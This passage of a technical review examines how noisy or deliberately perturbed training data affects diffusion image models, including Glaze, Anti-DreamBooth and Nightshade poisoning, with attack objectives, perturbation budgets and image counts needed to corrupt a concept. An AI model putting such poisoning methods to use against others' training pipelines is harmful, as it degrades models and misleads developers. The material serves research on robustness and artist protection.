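| 0.6 | 44% | 11.42 | 5.34 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 28.26 | 6.00 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 45.32 | 6.16 |

Training on only the 10% of images that were sharp gave an FID of 8.79. (The 2024 experiments gave 17.30 with the same share of the same dataset, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.) The slightest blur did so little harm that plain training on all the images worked far better than discarding the blurred ones, and the correction had almost nothing to fix. At blur widths of 0.6 and above, plain training on all the images was worse than training on the sharp ones alone. Blur this wide is no longer slight for such small pictures, and it affects nine images in ten.

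The corrected method extends the one for Gaussian noise. Blurred and sharp images look more alike as noise is added. Daras and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two apart at each noise level, and used a blurred image only at or above the noise level where the classifier did barely better than guessing. Treating blurred images as sharp ones still introduces a small error at those levels, but the network has ten times as many images to learn from, which reduces the random error by more.

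The classifier also measures the noise level at which flawed images become usable. On average, this was 0.22 for the slightest blur and 2.84 for the strongest, which is more than the whole brightness range. Images with JPEG compression at 90% quality, which usually look fine, needed noise of 0.63, or about 80 brightness steps per pixel. Random grain matters mainly at the first few noise levels, but a network can detect flaws with a regular structure under much heavier noise, so the estimate for grain doesn't apply to them.

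With 90% of CIFAR-10 compressed, the corrected method reached FIDs from 4.72 at 90% quality to 6.67 at 15%, all better than the 8.79 from clean images alone. Compressed images are therefore worth keeping, but these experiments have no plain-training baseline, so they don't show how much harm compression does without the correction. Compression at 90% quality is mild enough that plain training might do better than 4.72, since the corrected method learns nothing from the compressed images at lower noise levels.

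Flaws such as colour shifts, low contrast and fog are harder to correct because they affect the large-scale appearance of the picture. Noise hides large-scale features last, so images with these flaws become usable only at very high noise levels.

At low noise levels, by contrast, training on pictures of a different animal can help. Removing faint noise requires only a small patch around each pixel, and a patch of cat fur may look much like a patch of dog fur. Daras and colleagues trained a dog model on a tenth of a dataset of dog pictures, and adding cat pictures at low noise levels lowered its FID from 12.08 to 8.92.

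The flaws in real datasets seem to do less harm than these artificial ones. For ImageNet, the same researchers used an automatic quality score to pick out the best 10% of the images, and restricted how the rest were used in training. Compared with a large model that treated every image alike, this lowered the FID against held-out images from 2.88 to 2.78 without guidance, and from 2.73 to 2.53 with it. Against the training images and without guidance, the FID was 1.91 for both models. So ordinary training already worked well despite the blurred and badly lit photos in ImageNet. However, FID could miss some of the harm, because the reference images have the same flaws and a model isn't penalized for reproducing them.

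The difference was larger in a text-to-image model trained on data from four sources. One source, DiffusionDB, supplied 10.7 million of the roughly 38 million images, and all of its images were made by older diffusion models. Using these images only at high noise levels lowered the FID from 12.37 to 10.61. Images generated by the same family of models probably share many flaws, unlike a collection of photos with unrelated flaws.

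### A few wrong captions

Captions can be wrong even when the images are perfect. Chen and colleagues simulated such errors by replacing ImageNet labels with random ones and by swapping captions between image-caption pairs in CC3M. They corrupted 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 or 20% of the labels or captions. At 7.5%, about 96,000 of the 1.28 million ImageNet images have the wrong label.

The main experiments used latent diffusion models with images of 256 × 256 pixels. Each model generated 50,000 images at a range of guidance scales. These were compared with real images and evaluated on FID, agreement with the prompt, and several kinds of diversity.

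Models trained with up to 7.5% of their captions corrupted had better FIDs than models trained on the original captions, and their images were more varied. On CC3M, their images also matched the prompts better, as measured by CLIP. With more corruption, nearly all the measures got worse again, though some were still better than with no corruption.

Training on data with errors also improved two other types of diffusion model, as well as models later adapted to draw from outlines or segmentation maps. Errors that were less random also helped, such as mistakes limited to certain classes or captions deliberately corrupted using GPT-4.

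Their explanation is that exact labels encourage a model to stick too closely to its training examples. To make this precise, they analyse a simplified problem. Each class $k$ is a Gaussian cluster in $d$ dimensions with $n_k$ training examples, and the denoising network is linear within each class. In place of wrong labels, they add Gaussian noise of strength $\gamma$ to the vector that represents the label. They prove that the entropy of the generated images, a measure of how spread out they are, increases:

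$$H(\text{with noise}) - H(\text{without}) = \Theta(\gamma^2 d)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the difference grows in proportion to $\gamma^2 d$. The difference would grow this way if the noise widened the cluster slightly in every direction. The entropy of a Gaussian includes half the logarithm of its variance in each dimension, so raising each variance by a fraction of order $\gamma^2$ adds entropy of order $\gamma^2$ per dimension.

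A model can also be too varied, so more spread is not always better. By the second theorem, a little extra spread brings the generated distribution closer to the true one. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them falls by at least order $\gamma^2 d/n_k$, provided that $\gamma$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ for the largest class. This is plausible because a Gaussian fitted to $n$ samples by maximum likelihood has a variance that is too small by a fraction $1/n$ on average. Increasing the variance by roughly that fraction corrects the error, but increasing it much further overshoots.

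For ImageNet, with about 1,280 images per class, $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ is about 0.03, close to the 0.04 that Chen and colleagues estimate for the noise in their experiments. The theorem suggests that the benefit shrinks as the data grow. For a concept with 100,000 images, the safe amount of noise would be about 0.003, and the gain at any given amount of noise would be almost 80 times smaller than for an ImageNet class.

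The theory does not describe the experiment very closely, though. Adding a little noise to the vector for "dog" leaves it roughly where it was, but swapping captions can put the label "dog" on a picture of a bus.

Chen and colleagues also used the jitter as a training method. They keep all the captions correct but add fresh random noise to the caption's vector at every training step. They scale the noise so that its typical length does not depend on the number of dimensions. They tried uniform and Gaussian noise, and the table gives the better of the two FIDs.

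| Model and data | Ordinary training | With perturbed caption vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, ImageNet | 9.44 | 6.91 |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 6.76 | 5.51 |
| Latent diffusion, CC3M | 19.85 | 17.93 |
| Latent consistency model, CC3M | 23.59 | 22.91 |

Random caption errors may help because they add noise to the network's inputs, rather than because the captions are wrong. Adding input noise is an old way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, and caption errors could be a crude version of this.

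### Is the gain real?

FID pools the images for all prompts, so it can fail to reflect the harm that wrong labels do, as it largely did in Na and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. This can explain why the score doesn't get worse, but not why it improves or why the images also match their prompts better.

Guidance could explain part of the improvement. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the captions is random. The images with caption $y$ are then a mixture of images that belong there and images from the dataset as a whole. By the mixture formula for the score, the ideal prediction under that caption becomes $(1-w)\,\epsilon_y + w\,\epsilon_\varnothing$. Here $\epsilon_y$ is the prediction that correct captions would give, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the unprompted prediction, and $w$ is the probability that the noisy image at hand got its caption by accident. Shuffling captions leaves the images unchanged,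 and therefore the unprompted prediction as well. With guidance scale $s$, the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s(1-w)\left(\epsilon_y-\epsilon_\varnothing\right)$$

Random captions therefore only weaken the guidance, from $s$ to $s(1-w)$. When the noise is heavy, $w$ is close to $\eta$, so 7.5% corruption reduces a scale of 2 to about 1.85. As the noise decreases, the guidance returns to nearly full strength for images that fit the caption and drops to almost zero for images that don't.

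If the original guidance was too strong, weakening it would improve the FID, and lowering the guidance scale would give the same benefit. Chen and colleagues compared their models over the whole range of guidance scales, so a change of scale alone cannot explain the improvement. Some of it might still come from guidance that starts weak and gets stronger during sampling, which a comparison across fixed scales would not reveal.

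In theory, the noise helps models cover more of the true distribution, which should raise recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones. With perturbed caption vectors on ImageNet, the latent diffusion model's precision rose from 0.71 to as much as 0.76, but its recall rose only from 0.43 to at most 0.45. On CC3M, recall fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.41 or 0.39 depending on the type of noise. These figures suggest that the images became more realistic, but they give little evidence of the wider coverage that the theory describes.

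Later work on caption noise includes *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) and *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation* (2025), which corrupts captions and their vectors at rates from 2.5% upwards. The clearest contrary result comes from *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a controlled study of text-to-video models in which caption errors during pre-training did lasting damage to video quality. The researchers tested each model at six guidance scales from 1 to 10. Guidance could restore the accuracy of individual attributes when corruption was moderate, but it could not restore pixel-level fidelity at any level of corruption. When most of the caption information was wrong, guidance amplified the errors as readily as the correct signal.

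The captions in that study could be inaccurate, incomplete or both. Models trained on accurate but incomplete captions responded better to guidance than models trained on complete but inaccurate ones. A wrong detail teaches the network a false link between text and image, rather than just giving it less to learn as a missing detail does.

The study concerns video and a different way of corrupting captions, so it doesn't directly refute Chen and colleagues, but it does make it unsafe to assume that slight corruption helps in general. In the image experiments, a few per cent of random caption errors did no visible harm. That finding is better supported than the claim that such errors are good for the model. The results are not a reason to stop cleaning data.

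### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The guidance formula also shows why random caption errors do so little harm. Each image wrongly captioned "dog" pulls the prediction for that word towards whatever the image shows, such as a bus, a beach or a bowl of soup. Averaged over the whole dataset, these pulls amount to the unprompted prediction, which guidance subtracts, so they don't push the output in a new direction.

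Now suppose that all the wrong images show cats, which is what somebody would arrange who miscaptioned them on purpose. If they are too few to change the unprompted prediction noticeably, the sampler uses

$$\hat\epsilon \approx \epsilon_\varnothing + s\left[(1-w)\left(\epsilon_{\text{dog}}-\epsilon_\varnothing\right) + w\left(\epsilon_{\text{cat}}-\epsilon_\varnothing\right)\right]$$

The last term pushes towards cats, and guidance amplifies this push. There can be as many errors as before, but their effects no longer cancel.

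Bad training examples move the network's weights less when their errors are unrelated than when they agree. Suppose each of $m$ bad examples pushes the weights by the same small distance. Pushes in unrelated directions add up like the steps of a random walk, to about $\sqrt m$ times a single push, while pushes in the same direction add up to $m$ times a single push. A hundred unrelated errors then move the weights about as far as ten that agree. This is only a rough guide, because real examples are neither perfectly unrelated nor perfectly aligned.

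Not all accidental noise cancels out. Random grain has no preferred direction, but it does add variance, and the model learns that variance. Blur is worse because all blurred images share the same error, too little fine detail. That is why plain training did so badly when 90% of the images had a strong blur. JPEG compression divides every picture into the same grid of small blocks, so its errors also share a pattern. If an online shop puts the same wrong caption on a hundred product photos, those errors are as consistent as deliberate ones.

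## Why can a designed perturbation do what random noise of the same size cannot?

Random noise changes hundreds of thousands of colour values in an image in unrelated directions, so most of its effect on anything a network computes cancels out. A designed perturbation can make changes of exactly the same size, but with directions chosen so that their effects add up. Errors in different training images likewise add up when they agree and largely cancel when they don't.

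### A feature that adds up pixels

Suppose a network describes an image by a single number, a feature, which is a weighted sum of its $d$ colour values. All the weights have the same size $a$, but some are positive and some negative:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i, \qquad |w_i| = a$$

Suppose every colour value moves up or down by $b$. If a coin toss decides each direction, every term changes by $+ab$ or $-ab$. These changes average zero, and their sum has a standard deviation of $ab\sqrt d$. If each value instead moves up when its weight is positive and down when its weight is negative, every term grows by $ab$ and the feature shifts by $abd$.

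The aligned shift is $\sqrt d$ times as large as the typical random one. A 512 × 512 colour image has $d = 786{,}432$ values, so the aligned shift is about 887 times as large. Both perturbations have the same limit per pixel and the same Euclidean length, and they may look equally faint.

Random noise has less than a one in a billion billion chance of producing even 1% of the aligned shift, because the coin tosses would have to land almost nine standard deviations from their average. An aligned pattern can shift the feature as far as random changes of 8 brightness steps to all 786,432 values by moving only about 7,100 of them a single step, each in the right direction.

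No linear feature can give a larger factor than this, because the ratio of the aligned shift, $b\sum|w_i|$, to the typical random shift, $b\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, is largest when the weights are equal in size. The ratio is about 708 for weights that follow a bell curve, and at most 111 for a feature that depends on only a patch of 64 × 64 pixels.

To mislead a model, a perturbation has to shift a feature by a large amount compared with the natural differences between images, so a large factor alone is not enough. If all the weights are positive, the feature is the overall brightness, and the aligned perturbation makes the picture 8 steps brighter. That is 887 times the effect of random speckle, but tiny compared with the difference between a photo taken at noon and one taken at dusk. The vulnerable features are those whose weights form a fine pattern that photos rarely contain. Such a feature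 varies little between ordinary images, so even a faint copy of the pattern stands out.

### When the feature is not linear

In a real network, the gradient of the feature takes the place of the fixed weights. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient differs from image to image, so an attacker usually has to compute a new pattern for each one. It also changes as the image changes. The usual method therefore takes a small step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, pulls back any pixel that has gone over the limit, and then computes the gradient again. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, use 50 or 100 such steps.

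The last term of the formula means that random noise can have a systematic effect too. Suppose a feature measures graininess by squaring the difference between neighbouring pixels. If two neighbours each move by $+b$ or $-b$ at random, the squared difference grows by $2b^2$ on average, and these increases add up across the image instead of cancelling. A network can therefore easily detect random noise. But the noise only moves the network's features towards those of a grainier image, while a designed perturbation can move them towards those of an entirely different image.

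The encoder in a diffusion model is also harder to manipulate than the network in the linear example, because a perturbation has to move a whole grid of features at once. *Glaze* contrasts the encoder with a face recognition network, which can discard everything except the person's identity. The encoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the picture, including objects, positions and colours, so moving its features by the same amount takes a larger perturbation. Fawkes and LowKey, two earlier tools that hide faces from recognition systems, performed poorly at preventing style imitation even when their changes were highly visible.

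### What the attacker optimises

One family of methods tries to move the image's encoded representation towards that of another image. With an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, a chosen target image $x'$ and a budget $p$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \left\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x')\right\|^2 \quad\text{with the size of } \delta \text{ at most } p$$

Glaze makes its target by redrawing the artwork in another style with a style-transfer model. The subject and layout stay the same, so the optimisation uses the perturbation budget to change the style. If an artist picks the same target style for every work, the errors are also consistent across images. Nightshade applies the same principle to concepts instead of styles.

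The other family works on the denoising loss $L$. The aim is a model that handles clean images badly after training on altered ones:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta^*(\delta),\,x\big), \qquad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta)$$

Here $\theta^*(\delta)$ stands for the weights that training on the altered images would produce. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate perturbation. Le and colleagues instead alternate between fine-tuning a stand-in model and adjusting the perturbations to raise that model's loss on the altered images. A high loss means the network's predictions for an image are far off, so training on that image is likely to change the weights more.

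Some methods lower the loss instead, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, and Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) summarise the reasoning in *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*: a network has less left to learn from an image with a low loss. Lowering the loss can therefore serve the same purpose as raising it, by reducing what the network learns from the image rather than by making it learn something wrong.

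Zhao and colleagues choose the perturbation to raise the loss. An improved version of their method concentrates the optimisation on noise levels where the perturbation is still fairly strong and each step adds a good deal of noise. On the standard schedule of a thousand levels, their formula gives the most weight to levels around 150, where the image is still multiplied by about 0.88.

### Artworks and faces

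*Glaze* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on the work of each of 199 artists, four living and 195 historical. For each historical artist, it sampled 30 works and trained on 24 of them. In the main test, every training image carried a perturbation with an LPIPS budget of 0.05. Human artists then compared imitations with originals for the four living artists and nine of the historical ones, and rated how well the tool had protected the style.

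When the model had trained on unaltered works, 4.6% of raters considered the living artists' styles successfully protected, compared with 94.3% when it had trained on altered works. For the historical artists, the figure rose from 4.2% to 93.3%. In an automatic test, the share of imitations of living artists for which CLIP's top three genre guesses did not include the artist's own genre also rose, from 2.4% to 96.4%. Quadrupling the perturbation budget increased the share of satisfied raters across all the artists only slightly, from 93.3% to 96.1%.

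These ratings don't show exactly what the model learned. An imitation could fail because it was in the target style, because it mixed two styles badly, or because it was a poor picture. Style is also easy to disrupt in one respect, because a partial shift is enough. A portrait with some of van Gogh's brushwork is no longer a good imitation of a realist painter.

Le and colleagues studied faces using DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that ties a rare word such as "sks" to a particular person, so that users can prompt for "a photo of sks person". For each of 50 people from the VGGFace2 face dataset, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on four altered photos and generated 30 images per prompt. The table shows how often a face detector found no face in the output, and how closely the detected faces matched the real person. The average change per colour value is converted from the image-quality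 figures reported by Le and colleagues.

| Budget | Average change (root mean square, out of 255 steps) | LPIPS | No face found | Match with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 3.1 | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 9.3 | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 12.8 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 |

An average change of 5 steps made most of the outputs useless as pictures of the person. Out of six images from each model, human judges counted 4.72 of good quality on average when the training photos were unaltered, and 0.42 when the photos had perturbations at the default budget of 0.05.

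Le and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but their own LPIPS values cast doubt on this. The distance is 0.21 at the default budget, and *Glaze* describes its changes at 0.2 as clearly visible, although values from two papers may not be exactly comparable because LPIPS can run on different networks. At the smallest budget, where the change is tiny, the faces came out almost as well as before. A general measure of image quality still worsened from 15.6 to 33.0 (lower is better), so the model had probably picked up some texture. The strong results on faces therefore come from perturbations that people might well notice.

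The effect also depended on altering nearly all the photos. With three of four photos altered, the detector found no face in 50% of the outputs. This fell to 29% with two altered photos and 8% with one, compared with 7% for a clean set. If damage were proportional to the share of altered photos, a single one should have raised the rate by about 14 percentage points. Style imitation was much more sensitive. In *Glaze*, 87.2% of raters still considered an artist's style protected when only a quarter of the artist's works were altered. The two measures aren't comparable, though, because a slightly wrong style counts as a failed imitation, while a slightly wrong face still counts as a face in the detection test.

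One result from Le and colleagues goes against the idea that agreement between images matters most. They worried that perturbations computed separately for each photo might cancel out, so they tried pulling all four photos towards a single target. These versions had almost no effect, with no face found in 7% of outputs and a match of 0.57 or 0.58. Le and colleagues suggest that the perturbations were not strong enough, which would mean that agreement does little when each perturbation is weak.

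### Does random noise do the same?

Both sets of experiments compare altered images with unaltered ones. Measuring how much of the effect is due to the design also requires training on images with random noise of the same size. Zhao and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, although they trained small pixel-based models from scratch instead of fine-tuning. They altered every training image. The table gives the FID.

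| Change to the training images | Limit of 16/255 | Limit of 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Random noise | 31.50 | 65.13 |
| Designed against a fixed model | 34.01 | 79.91 |
| Designed alongside a model in training | 56.52 | 106.71 |
| The same, concentrating on certain noise levels | 60.75 | 112.67 |

At the lower limit, the best designed perturbation raised the FID by 57 points and random noise raised it by 28. The designed perturbation's effect was about twice as large, far below the factor of 55 that the linear example would allow for such small images. FID is not a linear feature, and it also gets worse when a model reproduces random grain. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of designed perturbations, because random values spread evenly between −16 and 16 steps have only 58% of the average strength of a perturbation that is at the limit everywhere.

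The perturbation designed against a fixed model did barely more harm than random noise. Aligning a perturbation with one trained network seems to help little when a different network will train from scratch on the images. The more effective perturbations were designed to account for the training process. In latent diffusion, by contrast, the encoder usually stays fixed while the diffusion model trains, so a perturbation aligned with the encoder stays aligned throughout.

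Zhao and colleagues also tried altering the images in only two of the ten classes. The FID rose from 8.55 to 58.17 for those two classes, but only from 4.27 to 7.81 for the other eight. This fits the prediction that the model learns each caption mainly from the images paired with it. For fine-tuning, they showed example pictures instead of measurements. After Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth on altered images, it produced poor pictures that repeated the training set and left out much of what the prompt described.

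Liu and colleagues report that random perturbations of the same strength as their designed ones did not affect what a model learned during DreamBooth fine-tuning. They mention this only briefly, so it carries less weight than a table of results would. Their designed perturbations, limited to 11/255, lowered an image-quality score from 0.15 to −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiments used photos of only four people, with four training photos each.

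The designed perturbation did more harm than random noise in both comparisons, but random noise was harmless in only one of them. This difference probably comes from the models. A small pixel model trained from scratch has to learn everything from noisy images, while Stable Diffusion has already been trained on clean photos and processes the new ones only through its encoder.

All of these tools and most of the models are now dated. Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and the unlearnable examples come from 2023, and their diffusion experiments used Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.1 or small research models. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes programs that other researchers have since built to detect and remove such perturbations. The original success rates are therefore not a reliable measure of how well the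 tools would protect an artist or a private person today. They are better evidence of how a designed pattern affects training when nearly every image carries it and nobody has removed it.

### Learning the pattern instead of the person

An ideal learner trained on faintly patterned faces would reproduce both the faces and the pattern, but the fine-tuned models often drew no recognisable face at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, the tendency of neural networks to reduce their training loss by relying on an easy cue instead of the one their trainers intended.

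In DreamBooth, the word "sks" has almost no meaning to the model before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it comes to represent whatever the photos have in common that the word "person" doesn't already cover. That is mainly the individual's face in ordinary photos, but altered photos also share the added pattern. According to Liu and colleagues, a fine, high-frequency pattern is easier to learn than a person's identity, and learning it lowers the loss faster, so the model learns to associate "sks" with the pattern.

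They add that this happens only if the perturbation creates a mismatch between the image and its caption. When they encoded clean and altered portraits with CLIP, the altered ones had moved away from the region for "person". A classifier built from CLIP was also more likely to label them as "noise". The caption still describes a person, and the model resolves the mismatch by associating the unfamiliar part of the image with the unfamiliar word in the caption. Random noise doesn't move the portrait's encoding far enough to create such a mismatch, which would explain why it had no effect.

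In experiments by Le and colleagues with mixed sets of photos, the damage shrank with each clean photo in the set, which is consistent with this account. If even one of the four photos is clean, the pattern is no longer common to all of them, and "sks" must also refer to a face without it.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the generated portraits were more distorted than the training photos. They take this as a sign that the model had learned an abstract idea of noisiness, not just the pattern itself. But guidance could also cause the extra distortion by making a faint pattern tied to "sks" stronger than it was in the photos.

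A more direct test is to give the pattern its own name. Liu and colleagues added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the captions of the altered photos and "without t@j noisy pattern" to the captions of images of ordinary people. If the model associates the pattern with the new words, it should be able to learn "sks" as the name of the person. The pictures improved, but the researchers also steered the model away from a prompt for noisy, low-quality images during generation, which could improve the pictures by itself. The choice of words also mattered far more than this explanation would suggest. The average of the identity and quality scores was 0.34 with "t@j noisy pattern" but −0.61 with "bhi noisy perturbation".

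The shortcut account is plausible, and it explains why such small changes make these models fail so badly. It best fits DreamBooth, where the model learns a word with almost no prior meaning from a handful of photos. A word like "dog" already has a firm meaning learned from many pictures, so the model is less likely to associate it with the added pattern.

### Structure in the perturbations

Martin and colleagues examined whether a network represents these perturbations, often called "noise", as noise. Their main experiments used four versions of each of nine images: the original, one altered by Glaze, one by Nightshade, and one by both in turn. They fed these to LightShed, a program that detects and removes such perturbations, and studied its internal activations. The activations for the versions of each image clustered together, and the altered versions formed their own small groups within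 each cluster.

Martin and colleagues also applied Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into waves of different widths and directions, to a second set of 42 images. Random noise that is independent at every pixel spreads its energy evenly over all these waves. They found that Glaze and Nightshade instead added energy mostly along directions that were already strong in the picture, such as those of its edges and shading. They conclude that the perturbations are structured, closely tied to the image content, and regular enough for a network to reconstruct.

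Some of this evidence is weak. One test looked for where the perturbation depended on the image's content by blacking out one patch of the original at a time and measuring the difference from the altered version. But the perturbation is faint, so nearly all of that difference is the brightness of the missing patch, and random noise would have given almost the same map. The Fourier comparison also can't separate the perturbation from random noise, because it includes only original and protected images. On the logarithmic scale used, even random noise would leave a trace of the picture's structure, since noise shows up least at the frequencies where the picture is strongest.

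The tests of the LightShed detector included random noise. They used 288 altered copies of one clean picture, made with six kinds of noise, six masks and eight strengths. LightShed flagged 94% of the copies with a pattern taken from Nightshade, 50% of those with a pattern from Glaze, and 77% of those with ordinary Gaussian noise. It flagged none of the copies with Gaussian noise enlarged fourfold. The detector is evidently sensitive to some kinds of texture, but a positive result doesn't show that anyone designed the texture to mislead a model.

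The study gives good reason to doubt that these perturbations are noise in the statistical sense. But a perturbation is effective because it is aimed at a network, not because it has visible structure. If the signs of the weights in the linear example looked random, the aligned perturbation would pass ordinary tests for randomness and still shift the feature 887 times as far as real random noise. JPEG compression errors have a regular structure but are not aimed at any network.

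A perturbation's effect depends on how its pattern relates to a particular network, which can't be determined from the pixels alone. The altered images stayed next to their originals in LightShed's features, while the portraits that Liu and colleagues altered moved away from "person" in CLIP's features. These results don't conflict, because the two teams used different perturbations as well as different networks, and an image can move in one network's features without moving in another's. For training a latent diffusion model, the relevant features are those of its own encoder.

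## How few altered images can corrupt a concept?

Even a determined attacker might control only a few hundred of the hundreds of millions of images in a web-scale training set. Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for this situation. They report that 50 to 200 altered images can make a large text-to-image model draw the wrong thing when someone asks for a dog or a car. They presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and it is also a chapter of Shan's 2025 dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*.

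### Most words are rare in captions

LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset widely used to train image models, contains 600 million captioned images, but only about 0.1% of them are associated with "dog". Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. They call this concept sparsity, and it means that an attacker who targets "dog" only has to compete with the dog images rather than the whole dataset.

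A model also learns something about dogs from pictures captioned "puppy" or "wolf", so a second count includes captions with related words, those that CLIP's text encoder places close together. On this count, over 92% of the nouns are still each linked to less than 0.2% of the images. Shan gives both shares for ten words common in prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The last column converts the first share into a number of images.

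| Word | Images with the word | Images with the word or a related one | Number with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 1,320,000 |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 1,020,000 |
| face | 0.13% | 0.85% | 780,000 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 294,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 240,000 |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% | 192,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 162,000 |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 144,000 |
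| palette | 0.018% | 0.38% | 108,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 52,000 |

A concept that appears in only a small share of a huge dataset can still have many pictures. Shan puts the number of training images for a typical concept "on the order of thousands", but even "alien" has about 52,000, and "dog" has about 600,000. Clean dog pictures would outnumber a hundred altered ones by 6,000 to one. Sparsity makes the attacker's task about a thousand times easier than the size of the whole dataset suggests, but the task would still seem very hard if every dog picture had the same influence.

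The 92% figure also reflects the dictionary more than what people ask for. Six of the ten popular words are linked to more than 0.2% of the images when related words are included.

### Wrong pictures under the right word

Before they altered any pixels, Shan and colleagues tried the dirty-label version of the attack, which puts captions about dogs on ordinary pictures of cats. They tested it on four models. One was a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three were already trained: Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd. The researchers trained these further on 100,000 new pairs from LAION.

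The attacks targeted 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects, 20 painting styles and 10 styles of digital art. People recruited online and a classifier built from CLIP each judged whether the generated images showed the concept in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dog, the attack counts as a success whether the image shows a cat, a teapot or an unrecognisable smear.

| Mismatched pairs for the concept | Trained from scratch, judged by CLIP | Trained from scratch, judged by people | Finished models |
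|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 77% | 82% | weak effects in SDXL's example pictures |
| 750 | – | – | 85% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 98% | over 90% |

People were generally quicker than CLIP to call a picture wrong, so the results don't depend on a quirk of the classifier.

The number of clean images a model had already seen had surprisingly little effect on how many poisoned images the attack needed. The model trained from scratch had seen an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept, and the finished models had seen 986,000, over 400 times as many. Yet the attack on the finished models needed at most about twice as many poisoned images. Clean images from earlier training evidently protect a concept much less than clean images in the current batch, which affects whether the counts carry over to full-scale training.

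Mismatched pairs are easy to spot, and many developers would now remove them unintentionally. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found that every model since DALL-E 3 with documented training data used captions written by a vision-language model, a program that describes pictures in words. Such a program would replace the attacker's caption for the cat picture with one that describes a cat.

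Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's creators, also attacked the captioning step. They alter a picture of a statue, by at most 16/255 per colour value, so that the captioning program describes it as a cat. The training set then contains an image with a false caption that no person wrote. On photographs, the attack succeeded in 89 to 93% of attempts, depending on the captioning program. This attack also leaves the picture nearly unchanged, but the perturbation targets the captioning program rather than the image model.

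### What Nightshade optimises

Ordinary pictures of cats vary widely. Some cats are asleep, some are half hidden behind a sofa, and the captions may mention the sofa more than the cat. The updates these pictures make to the network's weights therefore partly cancel out, which Shan calls destructive interference. Nightshade is designed to avoid this by making its poisoned examples consistent with each other.

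The attack starts with captions that are clearly about the concept it is meant to corrupt, such as dogs. It then generates typical images of another concept, such as cats, by prompting a clean model several times with "a photo of cat". Finally, it alters each real photo of a dog, within the LPIPS budget of 0.07, until its features resemble those of a generated cat.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each picture pushes the weights by a distance of 1, and only a fraction $c$ of this push points in a direction that the other pictures of the concept share, while the rest mostly cancels. A set of $n$ pictures then pushes in the shared direction by about $nc$. If $c$ is 0.05 for ordinary dog photos and 0.5 for carefully chosen poisoned ones, each poisoned image has as much influence as ten clean ones. (These values of $c$ are invented, and measuring the real ones would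 be a good test of the explanation.)

The target seems to matter as well as the perturbation. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze, which shifts features in much the same way, to attack a single concept, it performed poorly. Glaze makes each target from the artwork itself, so its targets vary as much as the artworks do.

### Fifty images, two hundred images

The attack success rate was 70 to 80% with 50 Nightshade images for a concept, and over 84% with 200. The dirty-label attack needed 750 images to reach 85% on the finished models, so Nightshade's optimisation cut the number needed to roughly a quarter or less. In one example with SDXL, 50 images were probably enough to make the model draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. Shan and colleagues also found fewer usable outputs with only 25 or 50 poisoned images, so an attack can make some outputs unusable well before it replaces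 a concept.

The cross-attention layers, which link words to places in the picture, showed the same change. When a poisoned model received a prompt for a hat, these layers linked "hat" to the part of the picture that contained a banana. In another example, they linked "handbag" to a fork. The attack had evidently changed the word's meaning in the model, rather than just making the pictures worse.

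Writing a more elaborate prompt did little to avoid the damage. Shan and colleagues tested prompts that put the poisoned concept in new settings or asked for it from other angles, in other art styles or with altered properties such as a different colour. The attack's success rate stayed between 89 and 91%. The poisoning also affected related prompts such as "puppy".

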